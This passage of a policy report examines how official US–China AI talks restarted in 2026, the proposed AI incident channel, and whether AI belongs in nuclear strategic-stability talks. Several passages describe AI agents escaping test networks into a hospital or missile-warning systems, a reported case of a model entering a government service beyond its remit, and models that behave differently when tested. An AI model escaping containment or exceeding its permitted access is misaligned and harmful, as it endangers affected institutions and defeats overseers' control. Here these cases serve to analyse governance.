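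Beijing may not have been pressing for talks either. In January 2025, Xiao Qian said the government might not yet be ready to discuss the subject very directly, according to China Daily. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept meeting throughout the gap, but this did not restart the official talks. Sullivan dates the change in Washington to the few weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how easily AI could find weaknesses in the software that banks, hospitals and governments depend on.

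## How did official AI talks restart in 2026, and what did they take from unofficial ones?

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, two years after the Geneva talks, they agreed that their governments would discuss AI again. Officials held the first exchange in September, during trade negotiations. Days later, the presidents set up an official AI dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Experts in unofficial meetings had already proposed much of this, but it is hard to show that either government got the ideas from them.

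### From Beijing to Washington

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the new talks on 14 May, while the Beijing summit was still under way. He said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to stop non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

Beijing announced the talks as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the agencies that handle AI in each country. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the summit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reported in July that few details of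 the talks were public.

Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's trade negotiations with Washington, led a delegation to the United States in September for the eighth round of trade consultations. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent used these meetings to press for a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Stan reports that the Americans proposed alerts for incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

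A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the AI session the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The claim covers only that mechanism, so it is consistent with the earlier meeting in Geneva. The spokesperson did not say who had attended or which risks they had discussed.

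Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the White House announced a formal AI agreement late on the night of the 25th. Earlier that day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, had said that the summit ended without one.

### Two versions of one agreement

The two governments published nearly identical passages about AI, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints together. In both, the governments describe the dialogue as a way to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and say they will set up a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Neither passage mentions armed forces or nuclear weapons.

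The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use this term, which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese version refers only to AI. The difference could cause trouble if somebody reads the terms literally, because many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. For example, a faulty image-recognition program in a drone could cause an AI incident, but few specialists would call it a superintelligence incident.

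The two sides also gave slightly different dates. The Americans said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", which allowed for an earlier meeting, while the Chinese said "in November 2026".

People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the full Chinese list. AI is seventh of the eight items, after trade and drug enforcement. The article then adds a promise, outside the numbered list, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Beijing therefore announced an AI incident channel and a military crisis arrangement on the same day without connecting them.

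The two governments also described the purpose of the talks differently. Xi told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate, according to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Beijing wants a larger role for the UN and for an AI cooperation organisation it has proposed for Shanghai. Bilateral dialogue suits both governments for now, but they would probably disagree about extending its results to other countries.

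### Bessent's agenda and the November exchange

Bessent gave a fuller American agenda on 10 November, in remarks prepared for a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which also runs the Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment. He also described a direct channel for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

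The wording on human judgment "in command of this technology" covers far more than the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons but is much vaguer, and could apply to a bank's lending software as well as to a missile.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that China's public summary of the September agreement included the incident channel, but not testing before release or human judgment. Those last two subjects were probably what Washington wanted to discuss. Bessent was also careful not to promise agreement, warning that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report on the speech.

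There is no confirmation that the November exchange took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not announced a date. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen that week would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have counted a conversation there as the exchange. Both sides have clearly acknowledged only the September session.

Specialists at a Brookings discussion in October had modest hopes for November. They wanted the governments to turn the talks into a regular, structured dialogue and to find a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings considered both feasible.

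### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a Friday night when the agent breaks out of the test network and into a Guangzhou hospital's computers. The hospital's engineers see an intrusion from American addresses and report a foreign attack. On Saturday, the company discovers what happened and tells an agency in Washington. An official there must decide whether to alert Beijing, whom to contact and how much to say.

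The governments have not published a rule for making the first decision. The American proposal in September covered threats to national security, while Bessent spoke in November of "serious" incidents. A real case shows why the wording matters. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed. If the service had been Chinese, American officials might have decided that national security was not at risk, but Beijing could easily have disagreed because a foreign AI system had entered a government computer.

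A low threshold would create a different problem, because officials might stop paying attention to the warnings. Suppose developers in one country record 500 cases a year of AI agents exceeding their instructions, and five of these affect the other country. A government that reported all 500 would make almost ten calls a week to the other country, 99 per cent of them about events that had not affected it. But if the government waited until it was sure an incident was serious, it could lose the hours in which a warning would help most.

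It is also unclear who would give the warning. The company would usually know first, but it might hesitate to report something that could damage its reputation or lead to a lawsuit. The agency it reported to might have no Chinese counterpart. In Beijing, the person who received the warning would have to find the hospital and reach the officials responsible for protecting it. A channel between two finance or trade officials could get a message to senior leaders, but those officials would need technical staff available at any hour.

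To help the hospital, American officials could give the time of the breach, the addresses the agent used and the passwords it might have stolen. They would be more reluctant to explain how the agent broke in, since that could reveal an unreleased model's abilities or help someone repeat the attack. Chan suggested beginning with "selective sharing", in which the governments exchange limited information and discuss incidents that are already public. This would be easier to start with than a detailed list of compulsory disclosures, but it might leave out the facts the hospital needed most.

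Beijing might not believe even a prompt and detailed warning. It could suspect that Washington had ordered the intrusion and was now calling it an accident. The Thailand group had already run into this problem in its exercise with two invented countries. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche similarly warns that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. He argues that the governments have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

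If nobody answered, officials in Washington would not know whether Beijing was refusing to talk, checking the facts or simply unable to find the right person. Crisis lines between the two countries have gone unanswered before. The governments could reduce the uncertainty by requiring each side to acknowledge a message within an hour, even if it had no further reply yet. They could also name a second contact and test the line every month. These steps would not force a government to answer, but regular tests would make a technical or staffing failure easier to recognise.

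### A naval model for AI incidents

Some of these difficulties are easier to solve before an incident than during one. In Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal written shortly before the September talks, the channel would be one part of a standing dialogue with four functions:

- Agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
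- Routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and each country's rules
- Setting procedures for notifying the other side of an incident
- Consulting afterwards and reviewing what happened

In the hospital example, American officials would use the definitions to decide whether to report the breach. Beijing would already know from routine exchanges how American companies contain their test systems, which might make the American explanation more believable. After the emergency, the two sides would discuss how the agent escaped and whether the warning had arrived in time. The governments have announced only a channel for notification and a general exchange of views. They have not yet said whether their arrangement will also include definitions, routine exchanges about containment, or reviews after an emergency.

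This proposal is modelled on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss how their ships and aircraft can operate safely near each other. Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in them. They propose a coordinating group of appointed representatives, with subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists below it. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, including incidents such as an unmanned vessel ramming a warship.

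The naval agreement is a mixed precedent. It has survived for more than 25 years, but its meetings stopped in 2022, when Beijing suspended military talks in a dispute over Taiwan. Regular talks can therefore stop during the kind of crisis when the two militaries most need them. AI incidents are also harder to review than encounters at sea. Officers can compare two ships' courses and identify who commanded them. To review an incident involving an escaped AI agent, investigators may need a private company's records, and the company may not fully understand why the agent behaved as it did.

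Kelly and colleagues also argue that the two governments need to talk regularly before the first AI crisis. Regular talks matter because officials can more easily interpret a warning from someone they know. The Track 1.5 nuclear talks suggest that building such familiarity can take years.

### Why trade negotiators run the talks

The Treasury is an unusual choice to lead American diplomacy on AI because it has traditionally had little to do with the subject. Asia Society attributes the choice to Bessent's long-standing interest in AI and to Trump having already put him in charge of the trade negotiations from which the dialogue emerged. Bessent is also close to the president and meets his Chinese counterpart regularly. But his small staff must coordinate with many agencies that want to take part.

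Asia Society describes the wider problem as a gap between expertise and authority. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the government's largest group of specialists in testing the most advanced models, but it depends on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot stop them from releasing a model. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

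Other agencies have more power but narrower expertise. The National Security Agency understands cyberattacks, but its spying makes it an awkward participant in talks with China. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The State Department's arms control bureau handles strategic stability.

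An executive order issued in June may make Bessent's first subject, testing before release, harder to discuss. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, so that agencies can test them for dangerous cyber abilities. Participation is voluntary. The benchmark is classified, so American officials could explain to Beijing how they organise the tests, but not the point at which a model becomes worrying.

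Authority is also divided in China. He Lifeng oversees trade talks and finance and has influence in the state planning agency. Another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees technology policy. The internet regulator approves generative AI services, the public security ministry investigates cybercrime, and the PLA reports through its own chain of command. He Lifeng can negotiate with Bessent, but he cannot order all these bodies to carry out an agreement.

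China has capable technical institutions too, but Asia Society finds no equivalent of CAISI with the same close relationships to government and companies. CnAISDA, the network that Chinese experts created as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes, does not test models itself, but some of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American export blacklist, which would complicate technical cooperation with it. The Commerce Department enforces that blacklist and would also supply many of the American testers.

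The trade channel has more political backing than the Geneva talks, where the officials had too little to keep the talks going. Asia Society attributes that failure mainly to the use of general diplomats who lacked both technical knowledge and authority over AI, but MacCarthy and Schonander had described the American delegation as technical experts. Its leaders came from technology posts at the White House and the State Department, so they knew the policy issues, but they did not run an agency that tested models.

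The drawback is that trade disputes can now interrupt talks on AI safety. In September, the governments extended their trade truce, due to expire in November, by only two months, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). American officials were still complaining about Chinese purchases of farm goods and deliveries of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products. If the truce collapsed, the same two men would have to manage the trade dispute and continue the AI dialogue. Either side might also offer cooperation on safety in return for a concession on chips or tariffs.

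This channel is poorly suited to military AI. Bessent and He can discuss criminals who use AI to attack banks, but they do not command the forces that might mistake an AI failure for an attack. Defence officials could join later, or the militaries could deal with AI under their planned crisis memorandum. Neither government has publicly assigned military AI to anyone.

### The case for talking, and the doubts

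Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defended the dialogue as a matter of "self-preservation". In remarks reported by Chow, she said that talks show Americans where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed there. She added that Washington could hardly exploit China's vulnerabilities without understanding them.

This argument may persuade Americans who distrust Beijing, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to say less. They already suspected that American proposals on AI were a trap. The Track 1.5 nuclear talks gave Americans the kind of insight Chu describes, though some of it later went out of date.

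Bessent has put competition first. In June he called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Less than two weeks before the September talks, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. American negotiators can therefore offer warnings and advice on testing, but will find it hard to offer limits on American companies.

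In May, Bessent also said that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. If he is right, China's interest should fade as its models improve. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about 9 per cent on benchmark scores in May and about 3 per cent by early October. China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel while the gap was narrowing. This is weak evidence against his explanation, because benchmark scores are a crude measure and Beijing may have expected other benefits from the summit.

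Some specialists think the talks can still be useful if nobody expects arms control. At the Brookings discussion, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that the two countries see the risks too differently and lack the data to negotiate arms control. He preferred to start with standards and guidelines. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie suggested technical exchanges on how to contain models during tests and how to evaluate systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. Such exchanges could improve both countries' testing without requiring either to slow down.

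### Borrowed ideas or similar ones?

Most of the official steps have earlier versions in unofficial proposals. They also have other plausible origins.

| Official step in 2026 | Earlier unofficial proposal | Other possible origin |
|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI | Advice from the Brookings and Tsinghua teams in June 2024 on what the next official talks should cover | The Geneva talks a month earlier |
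| Keeping powerful models from non-state actors | Chan's common safety guidelines; the scientists' London statement | Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model |
| Sharing ways to test models before release | The scientists' Venice and London statements; the policy report by Siddiqui and colleagues | The American executive order of June 2026 |
| Human judgment in command of AI | The Brookings–Tsinghua understanding on nuclear weapons | The Biden–Xi pledge |
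| Incident channel | Chan's emergency line; Xiao's contact points; Godek and Elmgren's dialogue | Cold War hotlines and existing military phone lines |

No public document shows that negotiators took any of these steps from an unofficial dialogue. The clearest links are to earlier official acts, since the governments had already met in Geneva and Biden and Xi had endorsed human control in one area. The only evidence linking the other steps to unofficial dialogues is resemblance.

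Unofficial proposals could have influenced the incident channel, but the most detailed ones may have come too late. Godek and Elmgren wrote in the same month as the negotiations, and Xiao's article on emergency contacts appeared three weeks before the summit. Officials may have read both, though Bessent's team had probably begun preparing its position by then. Chan's proposed emergency line and the 2025 Shanghai workshop on crisis coordination came early enough, but a telephone line between rivals is such a familiar idea that officials could have thought of it without them.

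The record of personal contacts is also mixed. Asia Society names Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, leading figures in IDAIS, among the Chinese experts most likely to supply the knowledge and trust that official talks need. It also finds that American officials, including those at CAISI, had not seriously engaged with China's AI safety community. If so, Chinese experts had little opportunity to pass ideas directly to CAISI, the American agency best able to understand them, though American participants in the dialogues could still have passed them on.

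In Beijing, the best-documented link to the unofficial dialogues is through the foreign ministry, which depends heavily on outside experts, including a Tsinghua institute whose honorary dean, Fu Ying, co-founded the Brookings dialogue. But the commerce ministry announced the September session, and He led the trade delegation. The foreign ministry may have advised them, though neither ministry has described its part in preparing the talks.

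The China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue may also have influenced what the official talks covered. Its American delegates met Wang Huning in August, after Trump and Xi had agreed to hold the talks, so the meeting could not have prompted that decision.

The September agreement does not define an incident or include a procedure for the two sides to investigate one. The unofficial groups had spent years defining terms, comparing tests and working through accidents, so the agreement might have covered both points if negotiators had relied heavily on that work. However, summit statements are usually short, and officials may add these details later. A published rule for the channel that used distinctions from the dialogues, such as the one between overall and effective control of an AI agent, would be much stronger evidence of influence than another general promise to communicate.

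## Has AI become part of US–China nuclear and strategic stability talks?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, and then held a second meeting with Vladimir Putin. In published accounts, AI came up in the first meeting and nuclear weapons in the second, and no account mentions both in the same meeting. The two governments have mostly kept the subjects apart since November 2023, when Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to hold talks on AI and officials met separately on nuclear arms control. The main exception is their 2024 pledge to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

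### One official meeting in three years

The two governments have not met on nuclear arms control since November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Beijing declined to continue the talks, citing American decisions to send arms to Taiwan. A dispute over conventional arms for Taiwan had also stopped the defence officials' nuclear talks of 2008.

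The two governments have had some contact since. In 2026, their officials met quietly on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings to discuss Washington's allegation that China had resumed nuclear testing. At the September summit, the presidents agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, as Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. The White House announced this agreement alongside the incident channel for AI. Neither subject required the two governments to discuss how their own nuclear forces might lead to an unintended war.

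Trump wants China to join a modernised replacement for New START, which expired in February 2026, but Beijing has less reason to accept limits. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 each. On the morning of the Shenzhen meetings, Trump told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. If he did, the United States would still have about five times as many warheads as China.

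The simplest reason AI had not become part of US–China nuclear talks is that there were hardly any such talks. In 2024 and for most of 2026, the two countries had no equivalent of the US–Russia "strategic stability dialogue", which met three times under Biden before the United States broke it off over the invasion of Ukraine.

### The Shenzhen declaration

The three presidents issued a short declaration after their meeting. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, and the White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) puts the United States first in the title. It has four numbered points:

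- Reform of the United Nations
- More production of refined petroleum
- Limits on the International Criminal Court, which has charged Putin
- Nuclear weapons

Neither the points nor the introduction mention AI, whether by that name or by Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The fourth point repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed this sentence in 1985, and the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) affirmed it in January 2022. The new part is a promise that the three countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

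The presidents did not say when this dialogue would begin, who would lead it or what risks it would cover. The Arms Control Association found that the declaration contained no steps to limit arsenals or manage their dangers. Its director, Daryl Kimball, told AP that the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks.

The declaration's phrase "nuclear risks" is broad enough to include AI. An American delegation could cite it to raise the risk of software misreading radar data. A Chinese or Russian delegation could reply that the presidents had agreed to discuss nuclear weapons, and that AI already has its own dialogue. Since the wording allows both readings, the first agenda will matter more than the declaration in determining whether the talks cover AI.

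The presidents' other remarks give little guidance. Trump spoke of reducing the number of weapons and the chance of their use. Xi repeated China's call for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, but did not repeat its usual condition that Washington and Moscow must first make deep cuts to their own arsenals. The omission, which the Arms Control Association noticed, may be the most important development of the day for nuclear talks, because that condition had long given Beijing a reason to stay away. But this was only one statement, and Chinese officials could bring the condition back at the first session.

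Nobody has explained why AI was left out. Russia may be part of the reason, since Sullivan recalled that it had opposed language on human control of nuclear weapons in multilateral bodies. Trump's attitude to regulation may be another. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. A joint sentence on AI and nuclear weapons would not have regulated any company, but all three leaders would have had to agree on it, and Trump and Xi publicly disagreed about AI.

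Including Russia also complicates the new dialogue. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Moscow has refused further progress on nuclear risks unless the United States changes its support for Ukraine. A dispute over Ukraine could therefore delay talks that Washington and Beijing might otherwise be ready to hold. When a reporter asked on 23 November about the effects of making the three-way format regular, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun did not indicate whether it would continue (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026*, 2026).

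### "Strategic stability" with and without nuclear weapons

Chinese officials used "strategic stability" in two settings that week. Before the summit, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the three presidents would discuss "strategic stability in major-country relations", using the term in its broad political sense (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*, 2026). In the declaration, the presidents committed to maintaining "strategic stability and international security", a phrase each government can interpret in its own way.

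The phrase also came up in Xi's separate meeting with Trump. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". It also covers trade, drugs, illegal immigration, online fraud, Taiwan and AI, but not nuclear weapons.

If the action plan follows that list, AI could come under the label of strategic stability while remaining separate from nuclear issues. Chinese officials could then truthfully say that the two countries discuss AI as a matter of strategic stability, while an American arms control specialist who uses the term in its narrow nuclear sense could truthfully deny it. No text published in 2026 connects AI to US–China stability in that narrow sense.

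### Bessent's account and Beijing's silence

The nearest thing to a connection came from the US Treasury secretary. On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on the role of humans in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him calling the understanding very important and describing it in three ways:

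- Humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The Chinese accounts do not confirm any of these. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. He did not mention armed forces, and Xinhua presents his words as a proposal, not an agreement. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", which places AI among commercial subjects.

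Xi's sentence was not new either. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported similar words in the Chinese account of the September summit, where Xi also proposed jointly preventing the misuse of AI. His sentence is therefore weak evidence that he agreed to anything further about military AI in November. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Neither government appears to have published a text of the understanding.

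Bessent may have made Xi's general remark sound more specific than it was, or Xi may have agreed in private to something Beijing preferred not to publish. The history of the 2024 pledge offers some support for each explanation. Beijing published that pledge at once, so its silence this time suggests a weaker commitment. But its main account left out the presidents' general sentence on military AI.

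For now, the understanding is best treated as one American official's report of a conversation. It covers a broader range of decisions than the 2024 pledge but is weaker in almost every other respect.

| Statement | Who has published it | Role of humans | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi pledge, November 2024 | Both governments | Keep control | Using nuclear weapons |
| Xi's remark in Shenzhen | China | Keep AI under control | None specified |
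| Bessent's account, November 2026 | One American official, in an interview | Be involved | "Any" military decisions by AI, or only "major" actions |

The difference between "any" and "major" decisions is large. Some warships carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor could not react in time. Putting AI in control of such a gun would break a rule requiring a human in every military decision, but probably not one covering only major decisions. Neither navy is likely to give up such defences, so the narrower reading is more plausible.

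Human "involvement" can also mean very little. Suppose an officer orders 300 drones to attack a port, and their software spends the next two hours choosing what to hit. Both governments could claim to have kept to the third version because a human was involved in launching the operation, even though the software made nearly all the decisions about which people and buildings to strike. The 2024 pledge is firmer on this point because "control" suggests that a person can refuse or stop the action.

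The broader wording could still matter in a nuclear crisis. Suppose an AI system wrongly concludes that an attack is coming and automatically orders truck-mounted nuclear missiles to leave their bases. The 2024 pledge would not apply, because nobody has decided to use a nuclear weapon. But the other side would see the missiles moving on satellite images and might take this as preparation for a launch. Under Bessent's first version, a person would have to take part in the decision to move the missiles. The second version would require this only if the two governments considered the movement a major military action.

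Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military AI. The interview that made the understanding public was mainly about trade and technology. In it, he also defended restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and said American companies had to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models. The trade issues will return in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami and may have to decide the future of the tariff truce.

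### What the Nuclear Threat Initiative had proposed

The day before the Shenzhen meetings, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, suggested agreements the two presidents could reach. Several would have made AI an explicit part of nuclear diplomacy. The table compares these suggestions with what followed.

| Proposal | Result by early December 2026 |
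|---|---|
| All three countries commit to meaningful human control over nuclear use | Not adopted. Bessent described a US–China understanding on major military action, without Russia |
| Senior-level channels for discussing AI and nuclear risk | Not adopted |
| Each country reviews its own nuclear systems for AI risks | Not announced |
| Better US–China crisis communication, political and military | Not in the declaration. In September, Beijing had promised a military memorandum, and both governments had agreed on the incident channel |
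| Talks on US–China notice of ballistic missile tests | Not announced |
| US–Russian and US–Chinese dialogues on strategic stability, including AI, cyber and space | Partly adopted, as one three-way dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation that does not mention those technologies |

Officials could use a senior channel on AI and nuclear risk before anything went wrong, unlike the incident channel for AI that the governments agreed to in September. They could explain which tasks they would never give to a machine and how a person checks a warning. They would also need authority over nuclear policy, which the people running the official AI dialogue do not have.

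The proposed "fail-safe" reviews would require less diplomacy. Each government would check its own weapons and connected systems for ways AI could contribute to an accident, a false warning or an unauthorised launch. It would not have to share the results, so it could be candid about weaknesses it would never reveal to a rival.

In a hypothetical example of what a review might find, a warning system examines 10,000 events a year, such as satellite launches, missile tests and large fires, and wrongly classifies one in 10,000 as an attack. It would raise about one false alarm a year. If the chance of a real attack in any year were one in 1,000, a false alarm would be about 1,000 times as likely as a genuine one. An officer who knew only that the system was "99.99 per cent accurate" could easily take an alarm to be genuine.

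Reviewers could test for this by feeding the system false data and watching whether officers challenged the result. They could also check whether a second sensor had to confirm an alarm, and whether that sensor used the same software as the first and so might make the same mistake. Changing what appears on the officer's screen might be enough to fix the problem.

Such reviews are acceptable because they are private, but that privacy also limits their diplomatic value. If Beijing announced that it had finished one, Washington would not learn what problems China had found or fixed. Three governments could exchange descriptions of their methods without revealing results, much as Americans and Chinese have discussed exchanging documents on how they test military AI.

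The Nuclear Threat Initiative's modest standard for success was that the leaders commit to beginning dialogues and give their officials clear instructions to start them. The presidents made a commitment, but any instructions remain private. Their promise of a dialogue is poor evidence that the organisation influenced them, because its suggestions appeared only a day earlier and a dialogue is an obvious thing to announce. The declaration omits the organisation's more distinctive proposals, which would have been clearer evidence of influence.

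### Multilateral forums and China's white paper

Governments have come closer to linking AI and nuclear stability in multilateral documents, but China has accepted only some of these. Before agreeing to the Lima sentence, it declined to endorse a document in Seoul that repeated the wider commitment of the United States, Britain and France. No statement by all five recognised nuclear powers contains a comparable commitment.

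China's arms control policy mostly treats AI and nuclear weapons as separate subjects. The government published a white paper on arms control on 27 November 2025, about a year after the pledge in Lima. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the paper calls for human control of weapon systems and for military AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. It also calls for armed forces to have quality controls and procedures for responding to risks. But the sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters do not mention dangers from AI, and chemical weapons are the only weapons of mass destruction that the paper connects with AI.

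AI Safety in China suggests that the drafters may simply have wanted to draw attention to a recent workshop on AI and chemical safety, which China helped to host with the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. Other Chinese government bodies have mentioned AI-related nuclear risks. The white paper is therefore not evidence that Beijing sees no danger, but it does suggest that, a year after Xi affirmed human control of nuclear decisions, Chinese officials did not routinely discuss AI when writing about nuclear policy.

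In an expert report published the same month, a committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, went further, warning that AI could endanger strategic stability and even human survival. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, with about 40 contributors. They proposed joint restrictions on AI in sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile-related fields, as well as emergency procedures for stopping dangerous experiments.

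The committee wanted a UN-centred framework involving many more countries than existing safety tests do. That would suit Beijing, which generally prefers UN-led governance, better than Washington. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, and AI Safety in China concluded that experts rather than political leaders were driving the discussion of extreme risks there.

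### How far AI and nuclear diplomacy have joined

The closest link between AI and strategic stability is in leaders' statements. The 2024 pledge connects the two, if only through its context, and nothing both governments have published since goes further. Bessent's account would implicitly cover a nuclear launch, since any launch would be a major military action, but he did not mention nuclear weapons in the quoted remarks. Neither the declaration with Putin nor China's account of the meeting with Trump repeats the pledge.

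The official agendas hardly overlap. The Americans want the AI dialogue to cover testing, incidents and non-state actors, while the nuclear dialogue is supposed to cover nuclear risks and proliferation. Terrorists using an AI model to help build a nuclear weapon could come up in either, because they are both non-state actors and a proliferation danger. This may be the easiest topic for the two dialogues to share, since all three governments would be potential victims. Discussing it would not address the harder question of how AI affects the governments' own forces.

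AI and strategic stability talks are most sharply separated among officials. Bessent and He Lifeng run the AI talks alongside trade, while the State Department's arms control bureau handles strategic stability. None of the three governments has named who will run the new nuclear dialogue. The 2024 working group on nuclear command and control that Kimmel mentions, if it existed, would be an exception to this separation.

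Only the presidents and their closest aides clearly deal with both AI and nuclear weapons. Xinhua's Chinese-language report names four of the officials who joined Xi for the meeting with Trump, including trade negotiator He and foreign minister Wang Yi. Both men were present for a conversation about AI, but that doesn't show that their staffs work together on AI and nuclear weapons. None of the four named officials holds a military post.

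Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and enters a Chinese network that carries data from missile-warning satellites. Because this is an AI incident, the company's government contact might use the new incident channel, if it is working. But it could also look like a military attack, which the planned memorandum on crisis communication might cover, and it poses a nuclear risk. An American economic official might not know why those satellites matter. The Chinese official who received the message would have to get it to the PLA before anyone there concluded that the United States was blinding China's warning system. The two governments have not announced which channel they would use first or who would coordinate between the channels.

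Unofficial dialogues have covered the two subjects together more often. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams discussed both in their two latest rounds, as did the specialists on protecting nuclear material who met in July 2026.

Even the unofficial dialogues only partly connect AI with nuclear risk. The IDAIS statements mostly leave out nuclear command and control, and nobody in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks represents either military. The experts who have done the most to connect the two subjects therefore know little about how their countries' nuclear forces use AI, and the officials who may know have not yet met.

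## Should AI be added to strategic stability talks or kept in a separate channel?

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the nuclear risk dialogue the three leaders promised in Shenzhen has no timetable. Its agenda is still open, so the governments could add AI to it. Some specialists favour combining the two subjects because AI could help start a nuclear crisis. Others expect that disputes over nuclear weapons would hurt the AI talks too. As a compromise, several propose separate working groups that answer to the same political leaders.

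### The case for joining them

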